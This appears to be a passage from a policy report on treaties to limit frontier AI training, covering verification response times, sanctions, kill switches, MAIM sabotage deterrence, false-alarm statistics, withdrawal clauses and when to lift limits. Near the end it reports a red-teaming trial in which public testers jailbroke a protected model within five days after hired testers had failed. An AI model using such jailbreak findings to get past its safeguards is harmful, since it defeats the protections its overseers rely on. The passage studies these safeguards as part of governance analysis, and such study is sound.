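Satellites may miss a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a 50-day response would be too slow for either of the lower limits. Seized sites are a problem under every limit, because the largest data centre already holds well over a million H100-equivalents. Members could not rely on diplomacy to stop a state that seized such a site, so they would need a physical obstacle already in place, such as slow links between groups of chips.

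Scher and colleagues define AI breakout time as the time a group would need to create superintelligence. Nobody can calculate it, but a low limit may leave a wide margin between the first violation and a dangerous model, which would partly make up for a slow response. Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen breakout time, since a cheater would have to build a chip industry first. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is worth doing while inspectors can monitor the chips instead.

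### What members can undo afterwards

States have sometimes reversed nuclear violations. Libya handed over its centrifuge parts, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before inspectors checked its records and material. But a government that promised to delete a forbidden AI model could not prove that it hadn't kept a copy.

Stopping a training run halfway is also less final, because anyone with a copy of the latest snapshot can resume it on other chips. A strike on the data centre might then set the cheater back only a few hours of training, plus the time needed to find new hardware. Once the model is finished, members can only limit the chips it runs on.

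### Comparing the penalties

| Response | When it takes effect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips and servicing | Over years | The state keeps the chips it has |
| Sanctions | Over months or years | They also hurt the states imposing them |
| Shutting down declared sites | At once with a built-in switch, otherwise only if the state cooperates | It cuts off ordinary users and misses hidden sites |
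| Cyberattack | Within days, if prepared | It may fail, and the target may retaliate |
| Military attack | Within hours of the order | It may start a war, and copies of the model survive |

Cutting off supplies would hurt a state that needed more chips every year, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Denying repairs would work even more slowly, because at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at the American supercomputing centre, a cluster would lose only about 1% of its chips in two years. A cut-off would work much faster if each chip needed a regularly renewed licence to keep running.

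Sanctions have a similar problem with timing, and a worse problem is that few governments could sustain them against the United States or China for long. One improvement, based on the Iran deal, would be to make the penalty automatic. Chip sales to an accused state could stop after a fixed period unless members voted to continue them, so the state's allies would need a majority to block the penalty instead of a single veto.

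Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that their draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters that would let either government shut them down permanently. Neither could then win a race by openly breaking the agreement. But the same switches would let a rival, or a hacker who had stolen the codes, disable much of a country's AI during an unrelated crisis.

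Article XII of the draft allows a member to use force against any state, member or not, when there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. The member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, the member must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites an earlier version of the idea, a 2023 article in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted signatories to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre from the air.

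Scher and colleagues think that states would act this way anyway, and that written rules make the threat more believable and easier to restrain. This is reasonable, but the review comes after the attack, and an attacker that sits on the council could block a finding against itself. The draft also relies on a broad reading of the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where an armed attack occurs.

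The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. The Arms Control Association calls those strikes illegal, and their results count against following that precedent. They badly damaged buildings, but inspectors lost track of the uranium that mattered most. The Business Times reports that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover, and notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. A state that expected attackers to use its declarations to choose targets would have good reason to leave something out.

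### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made a related proposal that needs no treaty. They argue that whoever alone controls superintelligence could dominate everyone else, so no great power would let a rival build it first. Each would disrupt a rival's project, starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating to cyberattacks and missiles if necessary. Since both sides know this, neither should try to gain sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

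Under MAIM, a state attacks first, based on its own estimate of its rival's progress, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a standoff under MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that either side could see enough of the other's AI work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret the evidence. Many laboratories may also share the work, and the spying needed to watch them would look much like an attempt to steal their secrets. A government that feared an attack on its own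 project might strike first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centre could lead to nuclear war. Measures that protect model weights from theft could therefore make matters worse, because they would also remove the milder forms of deterrence.

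Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone approves, and that it is better to make the temptation predictable. The original proposal included agreed steps of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. This is a good argument for preparing for sabotage but a weaker one for relying on it, because most of those measures need the same cooperation as a treaty.

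Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, would rather reduce the fear of a rival's lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose doing this by making the United States more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and reassurance.

### How likely is a false alarm?

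Suppose that a rival has a 1% chance of running a forbidden project in a given year. An intelligence service would detect such a project 90% of the time, but it would also raise the alarm in 5% of the years when there was none. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the project exists is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

About 85% of alarms would be false, even though the service is quite good at its job. If an independent inspection with the same error rates also found a violation, the chance that the violation was real would rise from about 15% to about 77%. A third such finding would raise it to 98%.

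These figures are invented, but whenever violations are rare, a government that attacks on the first warning will usually hit an innocent target. The extra checks that would prevent this take time. This is a strong reason to prefer an agreement with inspections to sabotage alone, because inspections let an innocent state clear itself before anyone attacks. It is also a reason to avoid limits that a small cluster could break in a few days, because governments that have to respond almost immediately will be tempted to skip the checks.

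### The right to leave

Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The member must give three months' notice under the NPT and six months' under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States used this clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Many states still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

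The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. The state must also place its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them, before it leaves. Scher and colleagues could not find this condition in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state remains subject to Article XII. This would prevent a state from doing what North Korea did, which was to build up a capability as a member and then withdraw with it. But a country that must give up its whole AI industry to leave has almost no right to leave, and governments may refuse to sign on those terms.

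Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice and no such condition. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to reach the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. But four months is also long enough for a departing member to get its own chips ready, so the other members would probably start preparing on the day the notice arrived.

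### What followed New START

New START ended on schedule. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. By the time it expired, little of it was working except the limits on nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia halted the required data exchanges in 2023, although both sides said they were still observing the limits.

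President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump didn't commit and again wanted China included, which Beijing again refused, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia wanted Britain and France covered as well in that case. On the day the treaty expired, 5 February 2026, the two countries agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces. Their negotiators also saw a need to start new talks quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

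Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months passed without a successor to New START. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

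Expanding a nuclear arsenal takes years, so a gap between treaties is not immediately dangerous. The expiry of a cap on AI training could be, because the chips would already be installed and developers could have their next training runs planned for the following day.

### When to lift the limits

Finke reviewed the terms of nine earlier agreements. They set dates and rules for leaving, but none specified how members would know that the danger had passed. A limit on AI needs such a test more than most agreements do, because members would be giving up large benefits for as long as it lasted.

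Finke judges possible tests by how accurately they track the risk, how easily members could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. No test does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to safety. Members could wait until AI caused few accidents, but this would be weak evidence about stronger models, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. A panel of experts could decide when methods for controlling AI were good enough, but governments might not accept its view of which risks matter most.

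Direct tests of safety measures are more promising but easy to misread. In one trial that Finke describes, hired testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the trial to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on the organisation's proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan follows the example of the ozone treaties, in which states first agreed in 1985 to study the problem and accepted binding cuts two years later, except that AI developers would face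 restrictions from the start.

The weak point is the fifth year, when a government that wanted to race would only have to reject every proposal and refuse the extension. Companies that expected this could stockpile chips and data in advance. The MIRI draft, by contrast, has no end date, and its limits stay until the United States and China agree to change them, so a government that feared AI, or simply benefited from holding its rival back, could keep them in place indefinitely. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke prefers, would lower the stakes of either design. Members could test the models trained at one level before allowing the next, and each argument would be about a small increase instead of the end of the agreement.
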